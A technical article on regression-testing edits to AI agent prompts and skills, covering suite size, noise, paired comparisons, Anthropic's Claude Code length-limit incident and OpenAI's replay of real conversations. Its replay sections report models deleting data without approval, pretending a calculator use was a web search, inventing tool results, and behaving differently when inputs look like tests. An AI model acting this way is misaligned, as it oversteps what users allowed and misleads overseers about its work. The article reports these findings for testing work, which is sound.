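# Building input suites for regression-testing edits to agent prompts and skills

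## Comparing two versions of a prompt or skill on the same inputs

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to a piece of software, to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. In software built on language models, the changes to test include edits to the written instructions that the model follows. An edit may be only one sentence long, but developers can rarely tell from reading it what the software will now do for its users. They usually run the old and new instructions on the same inputs and compare the results. How much they can learn from the comparison depends heavily on which inputs they use.

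An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, run a command or look up an order. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues until it finishes the task. The *prompt* is the standing text that the developer gives the model before any user input. It sets out the agent's role, rules and procedures. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, results and files.

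A *skill* is a folder of instructions that the agent opens only when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains the format, which the company published as an open standard in December 2025. The folder contains a file called SKILL.md, whose header gives the skill's name and a short *description* of what it does and when to use it. The instructions come below the header. The folder can also hold other documents and scripts.

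When the agent starts, it sees only the name and description of each installed skill. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill and a user who asks the agent to fill in a form. The model's context, which is all the text it has been given, then contains the prompt, the list of descriptions and the user's message. The PDF description fits the request, so the agent runs a command that reads SKILL.md into the context. Causing the agent to load a skill this way is called *triggering* the skill. SKILL.md points to a second document, forms.md, which the agent also opens before it starts on the form.

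The location of an edit therefore determines which runs it can affect. A new sentence in forms.md can affect only runs where the agent opens that file. A new word in the description appears in the context of every run, including those unrelated to PDFs, and can change whether the skill loads. Testing whether it loads requires separate test requests.

### From edit to verdict

Suppose users of such a PDF skill complain that the agent fills empty fields with guesses. A developer adds a line to forms.md telling the agent to leave a field blank if the user has not given its value. This is the *edit*, a change to the text of a prompt or skill that leaves the model and tools the same. The *old version* is the skill without the line, and the *new version* is the skill with it.

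To compare the two versions, the developer needs a fixed set of cases, called the *input suite*. A *case* is one test input together with everything required to run it: the request, the files, the conversation so far and the state of the tools. In the evaluation guide on the Agent Skills format's documentation site, a case consists of just a realistic user message, a description of what success looks like and any input files. The guide recommends wording the messages the way people really type, with file names and personal context. Suppose the developer writes 20 cases, each with a different form.

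The developer copies the skill folder before editing it, to keep the old version. Each case then runs once with the copy and once with the edited folder, always from a clean context, because text left over from an earlier conversation could influence the agent. A *check*, which can be a rule, a program, a person or another model, judges each run. Here, a short script can compare the filled-in fields with the expected values. For qualities that a script cannot measure, the guide suggests having a model judge both outputs without being told which version produced which.

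The guide recommends removing checks that pass both with and without the skill, since they don't measure what the skill contributes. That makes sense when deciding whether a skill is worth having. In a regression suite, these checks are worth keeping because a later edit can break something that the bare model would have done correctly.

Suppose that 3 of the 20 forms ask for a value that the user never gave. Those 3 go from fail to pass, the other 17 pass both times, and the developer releases the edit. Then a user attaches last year's form and asks for the same details as before. The old version would have copied the address from the attachment, but the new version leaves it blank because the user has not typed it. This is a *regression*, behaviour that is worse under the new version than the old one, and no case in the suite could have shown it. Developers do release edits on results like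 these. A length limit in the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also passed its tests before release.

### What has to happen for a difference to show

A comparison reveals a difference only if a case reaches the situation that the edit affects, the two versions then behave differently, and a check detects the difference. In the example, the comparison can fail at each step. None of the 20 cases has an attachment, so none reaches the situation. If the developer adds a case with an attachment, the agent may treat the attached form as supplied by the user under both versions, and fill in the address each time. And if the new version does leave the field blank, a check that only tests whether the output is a valid PDF will still pass it.

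Software testing has an older model of the same chain. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of University of Virginia course slides based on a textbook by Ammann and Offutt, lists four conditions for a test to expose a fault, abbreviated RIPR. The test must reach the fault, running it must infect the program's internal state, the bad state must propagate to the output, and the tester must check the incorrect part of the output (revealability). The slides give the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but mistakenly starts at the second item. The function runs the faulty line on both [4, 6, 0] and [0, 4, 6], but it correctly returns 1 for the first list and returns 0 instead of 1 for the second, so only a test with the second list can expose the fault.

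For prompts and skills, infection and propagation become a single requirement, that behaviour differs, because nobody can inspect a "correct internal state" of the model to see where it first went wrong. A tool can record whether a line of code ran, but a sentence in a prompt is in the context on every run, so every case literally reaches it. Reaching therefore has to mean, more loosely, that the sentence has some bearing on the case. The developer has to guess whether it does, and may guess wrong.

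In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested edits to the instructions of an agent that rates job advertisements against a candidate's background. One edit added an irrelevant job category to a shared rules file, which should not have changed the score for how well the candidate's CV matches each job. They ran 12 job descriptions three times each, with and without the addition, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the addition, the average score rose by 0.17 on a 1-to-5 scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), and scores rose for 8 of the 12 jobs. Two other edits, adding an unrelated 200-line module about recipes and reordering headings, produced no detectable shift.

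The evidence is thin because it comes from twelve jobs and one agent, and only one of the three changes was distinguishable from zero, narrowly. It is still relevant to choosing cases and checks. A suite built only around the subject of the edited sentence would have left this score out. No recommendation changed in any of the runs, so a check of the agent's final advice would have passed every case even though the underlying numbers changed.

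### How many cases it takes to reach a rare situation

Suppose an edit changes behaviour on a share *p* of real requests, and a developer draws *n* requests at random from real use. Each request has probability 1 − *p* of being unaffected, so the probability that all *n* are unaffected is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of requests affected | 20 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
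| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

*Chance that a random suite contains no affected request*

A suite of 20 cases will most likely miss an edit that spoils one request in a hundred. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 300 cases, or about 3,000 if the edit spoils one request in a thousand. By the same formula, if none of *n* random cases shows a change, the developer can be 95% confident that the edit affects less than roughly 3/*n* of requests. That limit is 1% for 300 cases and about 14% for 20, so an edit that harms one request in eight could still pass the smaller suite.

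These figures are optimistic because they cover only the first of the three conditions. If the versions behave differently in the affected situation only half the time, or the check catches only half of the differences, each case exposes the change with probability *p*/2. With *p* at 1% and 300 cases, the chance of seeing no difference rises from 5% to 22%. Repeating the same cases doesn't make the suite more likely to reach the affected situation. Running 20 cases five times gives 100 runs, but the chance that the suite contains no affected request is still 82%.

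Agent Skills recommends starting with two or three cases and expanding the set later. This is sensible for getting a first draft into shape, but a regression suite of three random cases would, about half the time, miss a change that affects a fifth of all requests.

A developer who has thought of the attached form can test it with one hand-written case instead of 300 random requests. If that case fails under the new version, the fault exists. Hand-picking is the only practical way to test situations that are rare and serious. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses this approach for software such as clinical research platforms. It sorts the risks into six categories and matches them with separate artefacts, including questions with known answers, requests for forbidden advice, attempts to extract private data, and attacks. A random sample of ordinary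 traffic might contain none of the last two.

A hand-picked suite cannot measure how often failures occur in real use. If 5 of 20 chosen cases fail, the 25% reflects the author's choice of cases, and different choices could have given 5% or 80%. Estimating how many users a confirmed fault will affect requires counting how often the situation comes up in real use. A random suite can estimate the failure rate only if future requests resemble the ones in the sample.

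### The same version, run twice

Developers working with language models found early on that a newly failing test is a less reliable sign of a bug than it is in ordinary software. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) kept prompts fixed and changed the model, comparing how well GPT-3.5 models released up to September 2023 detected toxic comments. Individual answers went from right to wrong in 10.9% of comparisons, including in most updates that raised overall accuracy. They concluded that a regression test for a language model should cover a group of inputs instead of a single one, and should allow for answers that vary when nothing has changed.

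Variation between runs can grow larger with agents, because each step builds on the one before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The runs covered three models, two agent programs and two settings of *temperature*, which controls the model's randomness, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation, because rounding in parallel computation and the way a server groups requests can still change the output.

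One pair of their trajectories shows how a small difference grows. The task was to change a class in the web framework Django, and the temperature was zero. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, the first run began to search for the class, while the second began to check the source code. The first run then looked inside a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. If a developer had edited the prompt between those two runs, the edit would have looked like an improvement.

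How large the variation is depends on the agent and the suite:

- *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times on 32 cases, with a model that its authors picked because it was of middling strength. 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 went both ways.
- *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran the much stronger GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. 42 earned full credit every time and six never did, which left two that varied.
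- Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, asked three models for tool calls on 150 cases, ten times each at temperature zero. At most 2.7% of the cases ever changed outcome.

Variation seems to be concentrated in cases at the edge of what the agent can do, which are rare for a strong model on easy cases and common for a middling model on long tasks. A published figure therefore can't replace a measurement on the developer's own suite. The developer can measure the variation by running the old version twice and counting how many cases change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test: two samples of the same unchanged model should differ only by noise, so any gap between them is the size of the noise. Kaplan also asks that anyone who reports "no change" state how large a change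 the test could have missed. He writes about retrained models, but both practices apply equally to edited prompts.

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise, but detecting small differences can take many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a developer needs about 9 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Their results fit the standard formula, in which each version needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² runs. These figures are for a suite of 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 44 runs of each version.

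Comparing two versions on only a few runs can favor the worse one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one machine-learning task and repeated each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A one-line edit will often make a smaller difference than changing the agent or model, as they did.

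### Comparing case by case

Much of the noise in a comparison comes from some cases being harder than others. If the two versions ran on different cases, a gap in their scores might only mean that one set was easier. Running both on the same cases and comparing the scores case by case removes this noise without extra runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends testing the differences between two models question by question instead of comparing their overall averages.

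Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, quantifies the gain using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a plain comparison of averages to reach statistical significance. Either pairing the results by question or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects even larger gains when the two things compared are closely related, as two versions of a prompt usually are.

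Take a suite of 100 cases, each run once under both versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 71 | 9 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

The pass rate falls from 80% to 75%. The 87 cases on which the versions agree don't show which is better, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 13 that changed. If the edit made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 9 or more heads in 13 tosses is 13.3%. Doubling this to allow for a lopsided result in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.27, so a 5-point drop on these 100 cases could easily be due to chance. With 13 changed cases, a p-value below 0.05 would require a split of at least 11 to 2. With fewer than six changed cases, no split is enough, so a suite of three cases can never produce a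 significant result by this test.

A p-value of 0.27 does not show that the edit did no harm. The test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, and in a modest sample, nine real regressions and four real improvements can give a non-significant result. The opposite error is to attribute every changed outcome to the edit. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. If a suite contains 26 cases that each pass half the time, about 13 will change between two runs of the same version.

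The developer can rerun the 13 changed cases several times under each version and judge them only on the new runs, because the first runs were used to select them. A case that passes all ten reruns under the old version and none under the new one has regressed, whatever the p-value for the whole suite. If the total number of runs is fixed, though, adding new cases is more useful than repeating old ones, because new cases reduce the noise in the average at least as well and also cover new situations. Repeats are worthwhile when cases are scarce or when the developer needs to know which cases got worse.

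The average score can also stay nearly the same while individual cases switch between passing and failing. Chen and colleagues reworded user requests in four ways that kept the meaning. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they tested, accuracy stayed between 80 and 82%, yet the spread in the case-by-case results implies that any two wordings disagreed on roughly 3 to 4% of paired runs. Their headline figure, that rewording matters 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning, overstates the contrast because it compares a spread across single cases with a spread across whole-suite scores. They reworded only the requests, not the standing prompt, but an edit meant only to tidy a prompt's wording could plausibly also change individual results without moving the average much.

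*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for the final verdict, declaring a regression only when the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and also exceeds a minimum size the developer set in advance. This avoids flagging trivial drops in a very large suite. The rule has two weaknesses for the comparison described here. First, its tests treat the two pass rates as coming from separate samples, which ignores the pairing. On the 100 cases above, a two-sided test of that kind gives a p-value of about 0.5 instead of 0.27. Second, a minimum drop of 2 points across a whole suite would let through an edit that breaks one request in a hundred, even if the suite covered all of them.

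## The length limit in Claude Code that passed its tests

In April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's prompt after several weeks of testing showed no regression. The limit made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the episode.

Anthropic made the edit while preparing to release a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model was wordier than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic added a line limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, "unless the task requires more detail". It released the line with the model on April 16.

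By then Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that went back to early March. Two earlier changes had also caused problems, but Anthropic had corrected both before releasing the length limit. One had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had introduced a fault in long-idle sessions. Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on April 20.

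### Which condition failed

Anthropic's description does not show why the change passed its tests. The original cases may never have reached the harmful situation, the two versions may have behaved alike in the cases that did, or the checks may have missed the difference.

The limit applied to nearly every run, since a coding agent usually writes something between tool calls. It probably did harm in fewer runs, such as those where the agent could solve the task only by writing more than 25 words between steps. Anthropic had observed that wordiness helped on hard problems, and the exception for tasks needing more detail applied only to the final reply. The original evaluations may therefore have had too few hard tasks, but this is a guess, because Anthropic did not explain how the limit caused harm.

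The original cases may also have included such tasks, and the agent may still have solved them because the prompt did not yet contain the other lines that later made the limit harmful. Or the agent may have done worse in a way that the checks did not measure. The scores may also have dropped, but by too little to distinguish from noise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the suite was too narrow, but Anthropic does not say so, and a varied suite with too few cases could have given the same result.

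Anthropic's staff had probably been working with the limit for some time. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's source code leaked on March 31. According to a code comment quoted in *Design Patterns, Tradeoffs, and Clever Tricks*, an analysis of the code, numeric length limits were staff-only at first, to measure their effect on quality, and reduced output tokens by about 1.2% compared with an instruction to be concise.

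When staff use the new version, they give it varied, realistic tasks, but nobody runs the old version on the same tasks. If the success rate dropped by 3 percentage points, someone who gives the agent 30 tasks a week would see about one extra failure a week and could not tell it from an ordinary one.

### How many cases a 3-point drop needs

Anthropic does not name the evaluations, give their size or say whether 3% means percentage points, so the following calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of its tests.

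Suppose the pass rate falls by 3 percentage points and 10% of cases change result, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. Give each case a score of 1 if the edit broke it, −1 if the edit fixed it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is then the drop, 0.03. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the variance of this score is the share of changed cases minus the square of the drop, which here is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of cases needed:

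*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ drop²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real drop. The answer is about 860 cases, each run once under both versions. A suite of that size would show about 56 losses and 30 gains.

| Drop in pass rate | 5% of cases change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
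| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |

*Approximate number of paired cases for 80% power at the 5% level*

With the same assumptions, a suite of 100 cases would detect the 3-point drop about 16% of the time, and a suite of 500 about 57%. If Anthropic meant a relative drop of 3% from a pass rate of 80%, the drop would be 2.4 points, and detecting it would take about 1,350 cases.

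The required suite size depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of cases change. Kübler and colleagues give this as a typical figure for models that engineers have modified to run faster or more cheaply, and a prompt edit could change more or fewer. The figure must also include cases that would have changed between two runs of the same version, so a less consistent agent needs a larger suite. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a similar size, 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but uses different assumptions that leave out variation between runs. With that variation included, a single run of 198 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Running each question ten times would lower this to 7.5 points, still more than double the drop at issue here.

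A developer who uses an ordinary power calculator can easily end up with half the cases needed. Several popular calculators assume the two versions run on separate cases, and return the number for one version only. A common adjustment for pairing multiplies this number by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. In Kotawala's example, with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the adjustment gives 515 cases, but the correct number is 1,028.

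Two measures can reduce the number of cases needed. A developer who is only looking for losses can use a one-sided test, which lowers the 860 cases to about 680. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping cases whose results are unlikely to change, since these don't help show which version is better. They cut MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, by almost half while keeping most of the cases that changed. Dropping cases seems riskier for prompt edits. Engineers who compress a model make much the same kind of change each time, but the next prompt edit may concern a task that no previous edit affected. The cases that never changed may be the only ones that cover that task.

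Differences between the machines that run the tests can also hide a drop of this size or create a false one. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous settings. Part of the difference came from crashes when a task briefly exceeded its memory limit, and part came from solutions that only worked with more memory. Both versions of a prompt therefore need identical machine settings. It also makes sense to run them at the same time, because Anthropic has noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally.

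### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the cause with a method called *ablation*. The developer removes one line from a copy of the prompt and runs both versions on the same suite. If the score rises without the line, the line was doing harm in that prompt. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt this way on a suite of 860 cases takes 51 versions and almost 44,000 runs.

Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". It does not identify the other changes, but a made-up example shows how such a combination can pass a series of separate tests:

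| | Without line B | With line B |
|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 80% | 80% |
| With line A | 80% | 77% |

*Pass rates for four versions of a prompt*

A developer who adds each line to the old prompt separately sees no loss, because the score drops only when both lines are present. Ablation finds the problem because it starts from the full prompt, and removing either line brings the score back to 80%. Ablation fails when either line alone does as much harm as both together. If the score is 77% with line A, with line B or with both, removing one line changes nothing, and the developer may conclude that both are harmless. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten lines have 1,024 combinations. For the last comparison before release, a developer can at least test the whole current prompt against the whole new one.

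Instructions outside the prompt can also interact with an edit. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that transcripts of its staff using Claude Code contained conflicting instructions within a single request, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The conflicting instructions came from the system prompt, skills and users' requests. A suite that runs the prompt alone, on requests that state no preferences, contains none of these conflicts.

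The ablation results also call for some caution, because checking many lines on many evaluations produces some apparent drops by chance. If an edit has no effect and a developer runs 20 independent evaluations at the two-sided 5% level, the chance of at least one significant drop is about 40%. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or whether the 3% drop was statistically significant. But the drop appeared on the same evaluation for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The line was also easy to remove, so it made sense to remove it before the evidence was conclusive.

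### Sessions idle for over an hour

The idle-session fault came from the program around the model, so it was not a prompt edit in the sense used here, but it shows what a test case may need to contain. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the agent can refer back to why it made a change. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

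The update passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. After users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The company fixed it on April 10.

A suite can't detect this fault if every case starts a new session. To reveal it, a case needs a saved conversation that includes the model's reasoning, a clock showing that more than an hour has passed, and at least two further messages. One message isn't enough, because deleting the old reasoning on the first turn was intended. The check then has to test something that depends on the later reasoning, such as whether the agent can still explain a choice it made after the break.

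Such a case can still start from a clean context, because a saved history that is the same for both versions is part of the input.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, can be routine for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the incident, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 11 open idle sessions and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user's habits don't show how common this is, but a developer with access to usage logs could find out by counting the messages that arrive after a long gap.

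A case's state also includes the files the agent works on. *Continuous evals in ci*, a lesson in Anthropic's online course, sets up a suite that runs whenever someone proposes a change to CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that Claude Code reads. Each case names a saved version of the code from before someone did the task, and the agent starts from that version. Every run of a case therefore starts with the same files, though this does not recreate an earlier conversation.

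### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure their effects. It also said more of its staff would use the exact public version. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it promised a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. A gradual release limits how many users a missed regression reaches, and those users' requests can reveal situations the suite doesn't cover.

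In July 2026, Cat Wu described the Claude Code team's current approach in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team starts with external evaluations, adds a larger internal set, and builds new evaluations from users' complaints, for example that the agent stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. A designated owner must approve every change to the prompt. Wu said the team still isn't completely confident that a given prompt change is an improvement.

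Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had cut more than 80% of the prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It did not say how large a loss would have to be for those evaluations to detect it.

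## OpenAI's replay of production conversations

Real users send an agent requests that its developer would not have thought to test. OpenAI uses logs of such requests as test inputs, in a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release. OpenAI compared models, but a developer can compare two prompts in the same way by keeping the model fixed.

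### How a replay works

OpenAI removes information that identifies users, then randomly samples user messages from a product's recent traffic. It cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The candidate model receives this history in a setting that imitates the real product and writes one reply.

Another model searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and settles on a grading prompt for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders judge a sample of real conversations, so OpenAI can see how far off each forecast was.

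Suppose a furniture shop wants to edit its support agent's prompt. In one logged conversation, a customer asks when a table will arrive, the agent answers, and the customer later writes that one of the legs is cracked. The test case consists of those three messages and the order record as it stood at the time. The developer runs it with the old and new prompts or, for an edit to a skill, with the old and new versions of the skill's folder.

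A replay never matches the live product exactly. Comparing the new version's replayed replies with the old version's logged ones would save half the runs, but differences between the replay and the live product would look like effects of the edit. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with one of its predecessor, which removes some of these distortions. For coding tasks, it ran both models on every history, so the results can be compared case by case.

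The card also suggests that prompts can affect the behaviour OpenAI measures. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it covers, took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI observed that system prompts urging persistence could make this worse, but gives no rates for particular prompts.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

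For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or inventing a tool's results. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its behaviour in use, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that error, the forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or about 7.

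OpenAI normally relies on a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replay forecast the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the share of unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real use, the rate fell, as the replay had forecast, from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them don't represent what people usually ask, so a new model can do worse on them and still do better overall.

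The 92% makes the method look better than it is, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Over all 27 comparisons, the replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Developers also need to know how often a forecast change actually happens. According to the rates in the paper's appendix, the replay forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons, but only 7 of those rates changed by that much in the forecast direction. In one of the other five, the replay forecast a fall in unsafe replies about self-harm from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

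Results were also mixed against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, the rate of false statements about tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the replay had forecast 198. For a prompt edit, the simple forecast is that the edit changes nothing, which will often be nearly right, so a replay is useful mainly for catching edits that change behavior substantially.

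Replay can also expose behaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. A retrospective audit of replayed conversations showed that the method would have revealed this before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that replay would catch rarer ones. Finding it also took an open-ended search of the replies, since no grader for it existed yet. A developer comparing two prompts could likewise have a model describe how each pair of replies differs before running any fixed checks.

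Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost all cases from conventional evaluations. If an edit removes a line telling an agent to ask before it deletes files, a model that is more careful in apparent tests may still ask, and a suite of artificial inputs will then miss the regression.

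### Replaying runs that use tools

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls to produce one reply, so a saved conversation is not enough to replay it. The files and records the agent used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another language model write what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its agent Codex. The simulating model received the original run, a copy of the code as it stood then, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model a real and a simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids, and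 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated run won 42% of the time. The simulation predicted that the seriously objectionable actions would be more common than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. OpenAI was still using the method in September 2026, when it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

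The original run is less helpful when the new version takes different steps, which is the purpose of many prompt edits. If the new prompt tells the furniture shop's agent to check the warranty before replying, and the old agent never did, the log contains no warranty record for a simulated tool to return. A small team can often avoid simulated tools by giving each run its own copy of the shop's database, restored to the state it was in when the customer wrote.

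Differences between the replay setting and the live product caused most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors. In the worst case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. To separate the causes of error, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the kinds of request were the same as in real use, any gap beyond chance had to come from the replay setting. A small team can run the same check by replaying the old prompt on its own logs. If the agent failed on 3% of the logged cases but fails on 12% in the replay, the team should fix the replay before testing any edit.

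### Histories written under the old version

In a replayed conversation, the agent's earlier replies come from the old version, although after release the new version will write them. Suppose the shop's new prompt limits replies to 60 words. A case that starts at the customer's fifth message shows the model four long replies, and it may well write another long one. The test would understate the effect of the edit. A replayed history can also make the new version deal with a mistake it would never have made.

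Models do carry details over from earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for data-analysis code using a technique called UMAP, then later asked for t-SNE instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

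The average effect can still be small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the user messages from 2,973 test conversations but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single replies sometimes mattered much more. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task in one message. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations. That figure would be lower for ordinary conversations, because they chose conversations that had gone badly and tried several replacements in each.

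Conversation histories from an older model also had a limited effect on OpenAI's forecasts. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2 and on conversations from GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But these rates are averages over very many replies, and the result of a single case could still depend on its history. Old histories may also affect tests of an edit that changes the style of every reply more than they affect the rates OpenAI tracks.

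A developer can avoid the problem by using cases that begin with the user's first message. Some later messages also make sense without the history. Huang and colleagues used a model to classify messages in public chat logs and estimated that 36% of later messages do. The developer can also have each version write its own earlier replies while the user's messages stay fixed, but this fails when the user reacts to something specific. If a customer asks for "the second one" and the new version has suggested only one table, the message no longer makes sense. A simulated customer could react to what the agent wrote.

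For its coding simulation, OpenAI mixed histories from GPT-5.5 and a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol. A small team could do something similar by having staff use the new prompt for a week and adding those conversations to the suite.

Even with a suitable history, a replay tests only the next reply. If the new prompt makes the agent ask one more question before acting, each reply may look fine while users need more messages to finish a task. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concern misbehaviour in single replies, not whether users got what they wanted.

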